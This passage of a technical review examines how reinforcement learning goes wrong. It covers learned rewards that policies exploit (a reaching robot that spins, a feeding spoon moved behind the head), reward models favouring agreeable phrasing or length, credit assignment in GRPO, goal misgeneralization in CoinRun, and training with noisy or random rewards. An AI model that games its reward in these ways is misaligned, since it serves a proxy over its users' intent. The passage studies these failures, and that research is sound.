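| **Success of policy trained on learned reward** | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| **Success of policy trained on true reward** | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| **Learned reward for the first policy** | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| **Learned reward for the second policy** | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

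The worse policy received a higher learned reward on every task. The policies had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was wrong.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training runs, and the robot spun far faster than it had moved in any of them. The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward movement in one direction rather than closeness to the mouth. The test pairs came from the same kind of runs, so they rarely exposed either mistake.

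With more preferences, the success rate for feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 preferences to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but the rate for scratching barely changed. Performance on scratching improved greatly when the researchers gave the network an extra input that indicated a successful scratch. The network's original inputs already contained the information needed to detect one, but it had failed to combine them.

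Leaving out a causal feature hurt performance even more. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network's input included everything relevant, and 4.0% when it lacked information about the food. Without that information, the network put more weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible.

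Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, whose main error involved a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. When Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect raters, the policies got much worse, though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

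This failure doesn't occur in every task. In one where a simulated animal had to run, the reward network trained on 52,326 preferences ranked the good policy above the poor one. The true reward there depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. Language is more like the scratching task, because a reward model has no single input for whether an answer is true.

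### Length and agreeable phrasing in language reward models

Moya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on preferences favoured long answers regardless of quality, overused numbered lists, or agreed with users' mistaken beliefs (sycophancy).

A 2026 experiment in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tested how easily a reward model learns to favor an agreeable phrase. In a training set of human comparisons, the researchers added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. So when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test set, they added the phrase to 30% of answers, whether chosen or rejected.

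A standard reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset fell from 70.6% to 59.2%. If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, 42% of pairs had it in exactly one answer. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone and kept its usual accuracy on the rest would score about 62%. The result is therefore consistent with the phrase outweighing nearly everything else in the model's scoring. On four other datasets, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

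The raters made their choices before the phrase was added, so they can't have favoured it. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to reward an agreeable tone purely because of how the data was put together. It doesn't measure full sycophancy, because the phrase doesn't endorse anything the user believes. The reward model also started from a language model that the researchers had trained to use the phrase, which may have made the correlation easier to learn.

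The same paper found that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions on mathematics problems, whereas the usual complaint is that reward models favor length. This could happen if rejected solutions in the training data tended to be longer, for instance because failed attempts ramble. Reward models can therefore learn to favor either longer or shorter responses, depending on the comparisons they are trained on.

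However, that measurement averaged scores over solutions to different problems, and the Bradley–Terry loss only makes scores comparable between answers to the same prompt. Harder problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores. A cleaner test would lengthen a solution without changing its reasoning and compare the scores of the two versions.

### Raters who favour a feature and models that infer it

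A reward model with weights of 0.33 on accuracy and 0.37 on length could have learned from raters who like long answers. It could also have learned from raters who care only about accuracy, if it measures accuracy badly and uses length to help predict their choices. The comparisons may look the same in both cases. To tell which is true, developers could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in length. If raters split evenly but the reward model prefers the longer answer, the preference comes from the model, not the raters.

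The robot and hotel experiments show that a model can acquire such a preference even when it doesn't come from raters, because a known formula generated every choice. They don't show how much of the length bias in deployed reward models arises this way. Some raters surely do have preferences about length and formatting, since *Diverging Preferences* found that they often disagreed about both. If raters favour length, a reward model that learns this is predicting their choices correctly, and longer training won't remove the preference.

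In an intermediate case, some raters have a real preference and the model applies it to everyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons could learn that jargon is good in itself, even though other users would find it confusing.

Researchers trained reward models on comparisons from two groups of raters, one judging answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. In the original data, each group saw its own kind of prompt. The models were told which standard to apply, but when the researchers paired a standard with the other group's prompts, all three models had accuracy below 55%. They had learned what each group liked on its own prompts, but not how to apply that group's standard to other prompts. Accuracy improved when the training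 data included more of these unusual pairings.

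## How a single score for a whole answer rewards its incidental features

Human comparisons and automatic checks score a whole answer, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Researchers call working out which parts of an answer earned its score credit assignment. The most common methods for language models don't attempt this and instead give every token the same credit. An incidental phrase in a successful answer therefore gets credit along with the step that solved the problem.

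### One advantage for every token

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The model samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the answer receives a reward $R(x, y)$. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$, such as the average reward on that prompt, gives the advantage $A$. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) becomes

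$$\nabla_\theta J \approx A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad A = R(x, y) - b(x)$$

The same advantage $A$ multiplies every term, so a positive $A$ pushes up the probability of every token in the answer and a negative $A$ pushes it down. *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that this penalizes correct tokens in failed answers and rewards wrong tokens in successful ones.

Even when every token in an answer gets equal credit, training changes some tokens' scores more than others. If the model gave a token probability $p$, the push on its score for that token is proportional to $1 - p$. A token with a probability of 10% therefore gets a push 90 times as large as one with a probability of 99%. The least likely tokens in a rewarded answer get the largest push, whether or not they helped. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind, in which unlikely and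 locally wrong tokens gain credit because the answer as a whole succeeded.

Pretraining gives a separate signal at each position. If the model predicts the wrong word at position 40 of a document, the loss at position 40 measures that error. In reinforcement learning, the model writes all the tokens itself, and a pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit of information about all of them together. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Zhang calls giving every token equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. When a long task fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after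 it.

### A phrase in four of eight rollouts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several rollouts for each prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight rollouts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful rollout has an advantage of $+1$ and each failed one has $-1$.

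Suppose that four of the eight contain the phrase "let me look at this another way", which has no effect on whether the answer is right. There are 70 ways to choose which four rollouts contain it. The net push on the phrase is the number of successful rollouts with it minus the number of failed ones with it:

| Successful rollouts with the phrase | Probability | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/70 | +4 |
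| 3 | 16/70 | +2 |
| 2 | 36/70 | 0 |
| 1 | 16/70 | −2 |
| 0 | 1/70 | −4 |

The probability that at least three of the four answers containing the phrase are among the successes is 17/70, or about 24%, and in that case training reinforces the phrase. Training is equally likely to discourage it.

The average push on the phrase is zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Over 100 independent groups, its total would typically be about 15 in either direction. Suppose a useful step also appears in half the rollouts, including three of the four successes, in every group. It gets a push of $+2$ each time, or $+200$ in total. The useful step's total grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the phrase's typically grows only with the square root of that number, so the useful step stands out more as groups are added.

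### When the pushes don't average out

Chance correlations change a model more when it is trained with large updates on few groups than with small updates on many. Suppose the model starts out using the phrase in half its answers, and each group changes the log-odds of the phrase by the learning rate times the net push. With 10,000 groups and a learning rate of 0.001, the log-odds typically drift by about 0.15, so the phrase ends up in about 54% or 46% of answers. With 100 groups and a learning rate of 0.1, they drift by about 1.5, so it ends up in about 82% or 18%. A consistently useful step in the answer would get the same total push in both runs, after multiplying by the learning rate.

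With few prompts, the phrase may also be rewarded because it tends to accompany the method that happens to work on a particular problem. Sampling more rollouts on that problem would not remove the link, because they would show it too. Training on a wide range of problems might remove it, because on some of them the phrase would accompany a method that fails.

The phrase can also become more common because it is already common. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a result of this kind for rival correct answers. If two correct answers have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the model samples $K$ rollouts with learning rate $\eta$, the expected change in their log-ratio is

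$$E\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct answer. The more frequent answer appears in more rollouts, collects more updates and pulls further ahead. In a small simulation with three correct answers, the one that the model initially preferred took over. Even when all the answers started out equally likely, chance differences in sampling made one of them win.

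The result doesn't carry over directly to an irrelevant phrase, because the phrase also appears in failed answers. Suppose a model gives a right answer with the phrase 30% of the time and without it 20% of the time, and the same figures hold for wrong answers. If the model could adjust each of the four kinds of answer separately, right answers with the phrase would gain more than right answers without it. The phrase would then become more common as wrong answers disappeared. If a single setting controlled the phrase in all answers, the gain from right answers would exactly cancel the loss from wrong ones. A neural network shares some of its parameters between answers but not all, so the effect is probably somewhere in between.

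Once a phrase is nearly universal, training has little chance to remove it. If the model leaves it out 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group will contain it in 92% of cases, leaving no answer without it for comparison. A harmless phrase will not lower the score on held-out prompts either, so that score would not reveal the habit. One commenter on *towards a typology of strange llm chains of thought*, a forum post, suggests that strange words in models' written reasoning are by-products of credit assignment, but this is still a hypothesis.

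The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a similar loop in 1948. He fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and six of eight developed habits such as turning in circles or tossing their heads. Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, then did it more often, and so was more likely to be doing it when food next arrived. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and observed the birds more closely. Their birds mostly came to peck as feeding time approached, even though food had not usually followed pecking early on. That suggests an inborn response to expected food more than an accident of timing. A policy-gradient update does work the way Skinner described, because its formula contains only the sampled tokens and their advantage.

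Unrewarded behaviour can also increase alongside rewarded behaviour. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that received 0.02 points per message learned to send duplicate messages. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. The diary entries may have been reinforced because they appeared in rollouts with many rewarded messages. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to repeat itself in general. One example isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

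### Is copying everything the rational response?

In *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, Oks (2026) argues that a good learner should acquire such habits. Oks wrote the essay in response to OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins. It claims that "overfitting is the Bayesian-optimal strategy in environments of coarse and sparse feedback". Oks reasons that if a complex output receives one reward and the learner can't tell which features earned it, the learner should reproduce them all.

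The argument draws on Joseph Henrich's work on human culture. People who live mainly on maize can develop pellagra, a deadly disease, unless they soak the grain in an alkaline mixture of water and ash. The disease takes so long to appear that its cause would have been hard to work out. Farmers copied the habits of those who stayed healthy, including some that had no effect on health, such as blowing on the maize before cooking it. Oks compares pretraining, which gives dense corrections, to biological evolution, and later training, which gives coarser feedback, to this kind of cultural learning.

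We can check when copying is the better choice. Suppose an answer with the phrase succeeded, and the learner believes with probability $q$ that the phrase was irrelevant. Including it costs a fraction $c$ of the value of a success, and $N$ similar problems lie ahead. The learner could always keep the phrase, or leave it out once and act on the result. Compared with always keeping it, the expected gain from the test is

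$$q\,N c - (1 - q)(1 - c)$$

The first term is the saving if the phrase was irrelevant, and the second is the success lost if it mattered. With $q = 1/3$ and a 1% penalty for including the phrase, the test is worthwhile only if at least 199 problems remain. A farmer who risks a fatal disease has much more to lose than one success, so copying the whole procedure makes sense. But if the learner is 90% sure that the phrase is irrelevant, the test breaks even at 11 problems, far fewer than a language model answers.

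Even when copying is the better choice, a Bayesian learner would not conclude that the phrase mattered. The success was equally likely under both explanations, so $q$ does not change. The learner keeps the phrase as a precaution and drops it when better evidence shows it is unnecessary. An ordinary policy-gradient update makes the phrase more likely without separately tracking how uncertain its usefulness is.

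Reinforcement learning also makes it easy to test whether a habit helps. In the example with eight rollouts, half already leave the phrase out, so every group is a small test of its effect on the reward. That undermines Oks's conclusion that strange habits are "inevitable", at least for habits that come from chance. The argument doesn't cover habits that the reward consistently favours, but learning those is not overfitting in the strict sense, because more feedback from the same source would favour them too.

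Feedback on every token does not solve the problem by itself. Oks describes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as scoring entire outputs, but supervised fine-tuning has a target for every token and still teaches a model to pad its answers if the demonstrations are padded.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested a learner that tracks its uncertainty. In some of their simulated tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so on good runs calm water coincides with reaching the goal, and a reward model may learn to reward calm water anywhere. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and selects for ranking the runs that should reduce its uncertainty most.

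On a task with lava to avoid, this method earned an average return of 17.65, compared with 8.70 for standard preference learning, mainly because it learned the wrong goal less often. The evidence is fairly weak, with only five repeats per task. A rival method that also chose informative comparisons, but one pair at a time, was often no better than the standard approach. Tracking uncertainty can help, but only if the learner also gets comparisons that distinguish between the possible explanations.

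### Two early cases from video games

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, on automatically generated levels. The agent started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, so no training level distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

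Counting coins can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that always moved right, choosing at random whether to run, jump or drop, got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably collected most of its coins because they happened to be on its path.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins placed anywhere.

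The CoinRun agent was trained with a second network, the critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Training used those estimates to assign credit to individual actions instead of relying on a single score for the whole episode. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the agent had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

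In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that respond to irrelevant parts of what they see. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels affected the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000, presumably because the display showed how far it had got through a memorised level.

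Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. The scoreboard was therefore a modest cause of poor generalization. Clouds and background textures also affected the agents' choices.

A simplified model in the same paper shows why the number of levels matters. The agent receives the true state of the game, $s$, in two forms: $W_c s$, which is the same on every level, and $W_\theta s$, which each level scrambles differently. On a single level, either form is enough to work out the best action, so the agent can put a weight of $\alpha$ on the first and $1 - \alpha$ on the second and act equally well for any $\alpha$. On a new level, only $\alpha = 1$ works. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version that gradient descent from a random start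 can't remove the part of the policy that depends on the level. In their simulations, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of scrambled inputs.

The Sonic agents overfitted in the strict sense, because what they learned failed on new levels of the same game. The CoinRun agent had instead learned a shortcut, which worked on new levels as long as the coin stayed on the right.

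### Experiments with finer-grained credit

Recent methods try to give more credit to the tokens that matter. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, masked each token of a solution in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities for the final answer changed. They shifted credit toward tokens with a large effect and kept the total the same. These are the average scores for a model with 7 billion parameters on five mathematics tests:

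| Credit given to tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.2 |
| Equal | 51.3 |
| Random | 51.1 |
| More where the model was uncertain | 52.5 |
| More where masking changed the final answer | 53.7 |

Equal credit accounted for most of the improvement, and better credit added 2.4 points. Random weights made almost no difference. This fits the calculation for the irrelevant phrase, because errors in credit that are independent across rollouts largely cancel. But solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show how much equal credit hurts performance on much longer tasks.

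To find pivotal tokens, Li and colleagues also replaced a token in a correct solution with the model's second choice, let the model finish from there, and recorded whether the answer became wrong. Across 500 solutions, their masking score identified more pivotal tokens than the model's uncertainty did. But masking measures what the model's answer depends on, which may not be what makes the answer right. If the model already relied on a spurious cue, masking the cue would change its answer, and the method could give the cue extra credit. The researchers measured accuracy but did not test whether irrelevant habits became rarer.

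Another approach rewards useful intermediate steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a model to question a simulated patient and then choose a treatment or other action. The reward was the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question. In the diagnostic task, the best possible strategy averaged about 3.9 questions, but training on this reward alone cut the model's questions from 2.5 to 1.8.

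The researchers then added a bonus during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. For each case, they sampled 12 dialogues and checked whether at least one came close to the best possible reward. At least one did in 38% of the 35 moderate-risk cases with the original reward and 67% with the bonus, averaged over three training runs each. The model still asked only 2.1 questions on average. The test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to show whether the bonus made the model safer for them.

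A model can learn to pursue the bonus itself. In a separate dosing task, a large bonus led the model to ask 4.1 questions when the best strategy needed about 2.8, and its overall results got worse. Murphy and Saenz also added the bonuses into one total for the whole dialogue, so their method changed which dialogues scored well but still gave every token in a dialogue the same advantage.

Zhang defines the credit for an action as its causal effect on average reward compared with an alternative, measured by restoring the exact situation, substituting the alternative, and continuing in the same way. Records of past runs may not be enough to calculate this. Suppose an agent uses tool A when a hidden condition holds and tool B when it doesn't, and succeeds every time. Tool A might always work while B fails when the condition holds, or B might always work while A fails when it doesn't. A is the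 better tool in the first case and B in the second, but the records would be identical. To find out which is better, a developer would have to restore some of those situations and try the other tool.

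## What wrong and random rewards teach in reinforcement learning

Even a reward that correctly identifies successful answers can reinforce incidental habits. An automatic checker can also get the reward wrong, by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison of two checkers on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 mathematics problems. A program that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

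### How the two error rates set the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such errors do to training with GRPO. Their result depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a $J$ of 0. The rule-based program above has a $J$ of about 0.9, and the language model has a $J$ of about 0.5.

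Suppose a model gets a question right in 50 of 100 rollouts. The language-model checker rewards about 42 of the 50 correct rollouts and 17 of the 50 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.59 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so a correct rollout has an average advantage of $(0.84 - 0.59)/0.49 = +0.51$ and a wrong one has $-0.51$. With a perfect checker, the advantages would be $+1$ and $-1$. Training with the language-model checker therefore still favours correct answers, but only about half as strongly.

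If the answer key contains a common mistake that 25 of the 100 rollouts also make, the checker rejects all 50 correct rollouts and accepts 25 of the 50 wrong ones, so $J = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The average advantage is $-0.58$ for a correct rollout and $+0.58$ for a wrong one, so further training makes the model worse at this question.

In general, if $p$ is the share of rollouts that are wrong, Rad and colleagues show that it changes at the rate

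$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. By this equation, a model that starts at 50% accuracy needs about 2.2 times as many steps to reach 90% with the language-model checker as with a perfect one. Errors therefore change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, as long as $J$ stays positive.

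This analysis assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. It averages over many rollouts, and its basic version omits the usual limits on how far an update or the whole training run can move the model being trained. That model must also find a correct answer occasionally, since otherwise there is no correct answer to reinforce. If $J$ changes during training, the equation gives only the direction at that moment.

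Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But $J$ didn't determine the size of the improvement. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 without errors. At a $J$ of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. They add that a penalty for moving away from the starting model can make such a loss permanent, because training then settles before the wrong answers have disappeared.

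### Random rewards that raised test scores

A coin toss rewards half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so its $J$ is zero and it should produce no systematic improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics that started at 49.4% on MATH-500. They trained it for 300 steps with GRPO and several different rewards:

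| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of rollouts at random led to similar improvements, but at different speeds. Never giving a reward changed nothing, because every advantage was then zero.

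The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models barely improved or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after every model's training data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, around 90% or more of its solutions contained code. Prompting the model to write code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its accuracy. This suggests that writing code partly causes this model's correct answers, and that the correlation isn't only due to the model using code on easier problems.

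Writing code more often can explain only some of the improvement. If every solution contained code and those solutions stayed 60.9% accurate, overall accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4-point gain. It is also unclear why random rewards would make code more common.

### Does clipping amplify old habits?

GRPO normally clips its updates. Once a token in a rewarded answer has become more likely by a set fraction, often 20%, GRPO stops raising its probability. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but one at 1% only to 1.2%. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens habits the model already has, even if the rewards are random. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing code.

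Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved with random rewards, often more than with clipping on. When clipping was on, it affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a small bias in one direction adds up over many rollouts, while random pushes largely cancel.

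The model's answers became less varied when it was trained with clipping and more varied when it was trained without it. Accuracy could rise in either case, so a narrower range of answers does not explain the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little when the researchers switched to harder training problems.

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to models that are already accurate. If correct rollouts earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, subtracting the average reward in a group of 16 gives the correct rollouts a combined push of 4 when 8 are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Random rewards remove this whole push on average, so a stronger model loses less, but neither model is left with an average push towards correct answers. This helps to explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

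### Does the model recall the test answers?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen MATH-500 during pretraining. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that spurious rewards lead a model that has seen the test problems to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit this hypothesis, as does the cited study's finding that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated test.

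But random rewards have also helped on tasks that the models are unlikely to have memorised. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained a general Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size and measured the change in points on several tasks:

| Task | Qwen, correct rewards | Qwen, random rewards | Llama, correct rewards | Llama, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | +30.2 | +16.7 | +6.1 | −5.7 |
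| **Operation (logic)** | +55.2 | +26.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 |
| **SynLogic (puzzles)** | +41.1 | +8.7 | +20.2 | −0.8 |
| **BBH (multi-step reasoning)** | +17.5 | −12.5 | +10.5 | −6.5 |

Neither model could complete any Operation problem from part of its text, yet both improved on that task with random rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work when the model can already solve a task in at least one of several attempts. But Qwen also gained 8.7 points on SynLogic, which they class as a poor match. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format, since rewarding Qwen only for format raised its Operation score by 10 points.

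Contamination doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, gained less than the larger model. They got comparable gains from a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. They present this as evidence that the gains don't come from recalling test answers, but both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

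### The same random rewards in two versions of a model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same rollouts and random rewards, 16 times for each source of rollouts.

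| Rollouts from | Earlier version, average gain | Later version, average gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| **Later version** | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The rewarded answers were identical, so their quality can't explain why the later version gained more. Something about the model itself must have mattered.

Results varied widely between runs. With the earlier version's rollouts, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The averages are the fairer measure because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, which random rewards don't provide.

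Random changes can raise an average because a low score has more room to rise than to fall. If a model uses a helpful method 10% of the time, raising its log-odds by 2 takes it to 45% and lowering them by 2 takes it to about 1.5%, for an average of 23%. This effect might explain part of the gain in OLMo-2-7B. It does not explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code, since the same changes would, on average, make a habit that starts at 65% less common.

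In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version of OLMo-2-7B initially scored 20.5% on real problems and reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Training can apparently strengthen a general way of answering maths questions even when it uses neither real questions nor an informative reward.

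Clipping is therefore not necessary for these gains, and recall of test answers can't explain all of them. What the model learned before reinforcement learning clearly matters, but nobody has yet shown exactly how random updates bring it out. A developer who sees a higher score after training with a new reward can't assume that the reward taught the model anything. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a control and testing several model families.

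### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

Many of the answers in the training run that rewarded wrong answers were also right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports a re-check of the labels used by Shao and colleagues, in which eight of a sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker did not recognise the same answer in a different form. The researchers who did the re-check had a language model list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with those lists, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems.

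After training on the remaining wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. It scored no higher than after training that rewarded any boxed answer. Even 10% wrong labels lowered scores by about 1.5 points on average across the tests. With 50% wrong labels, five modified training algorithms still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with correct labels. One of those algorithms corrects for noise and was given the true error rates.

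Using random whole numbers as labels was worse, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A random number rarely matches any of the model's answers, so rewards are rare, but an answer that does earn one is nearly always wrong. If it is the only rewarded answer among 16 rollouts, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, which may explain the drop.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong labels performed about as well as those trained with clean labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama models did worse on those subjects and Qwen models did worse on graph problems.

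| | *Noisy Data is Destructive* | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of wrong labels** | The model's own wrong answers, random numbers, and human errors | The model's most frequent wrong answer |
| **Re-check of wrong labels** | Yes, which removed 16.4% | None described in the main text |
| **Models** | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics, and five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters for database queries | Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
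| **Training questions** | Problems that the model had answered wrongly by majority vote, in the main test | Problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |

Gupta and Joshi explain a related conflict by distinguishing between types of noise. In a study they cite, randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. They contrast random flips with wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, which do more harm. That distinction can't explain the conflict here, because both teams used the model's own mistakes.

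The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between the studies either. Rahman and colleagues found the greatest tolerance for wrong labels in Qwen models on mathematics, the same combination that suffered in the other study. If 16.4% of their replacement labels were also correct, their wrong-label rates of 30% and 70% would drop to about 25% and 59%, which are still high.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as tolerating noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive* treats any shortfall from clean training as damage. Rahman and colleagues ask whether results stay close to clean training at 30% noise and whether the model still improves at all at 70%. A model can keep improving and still end up several points worse than it would have with correct labels.

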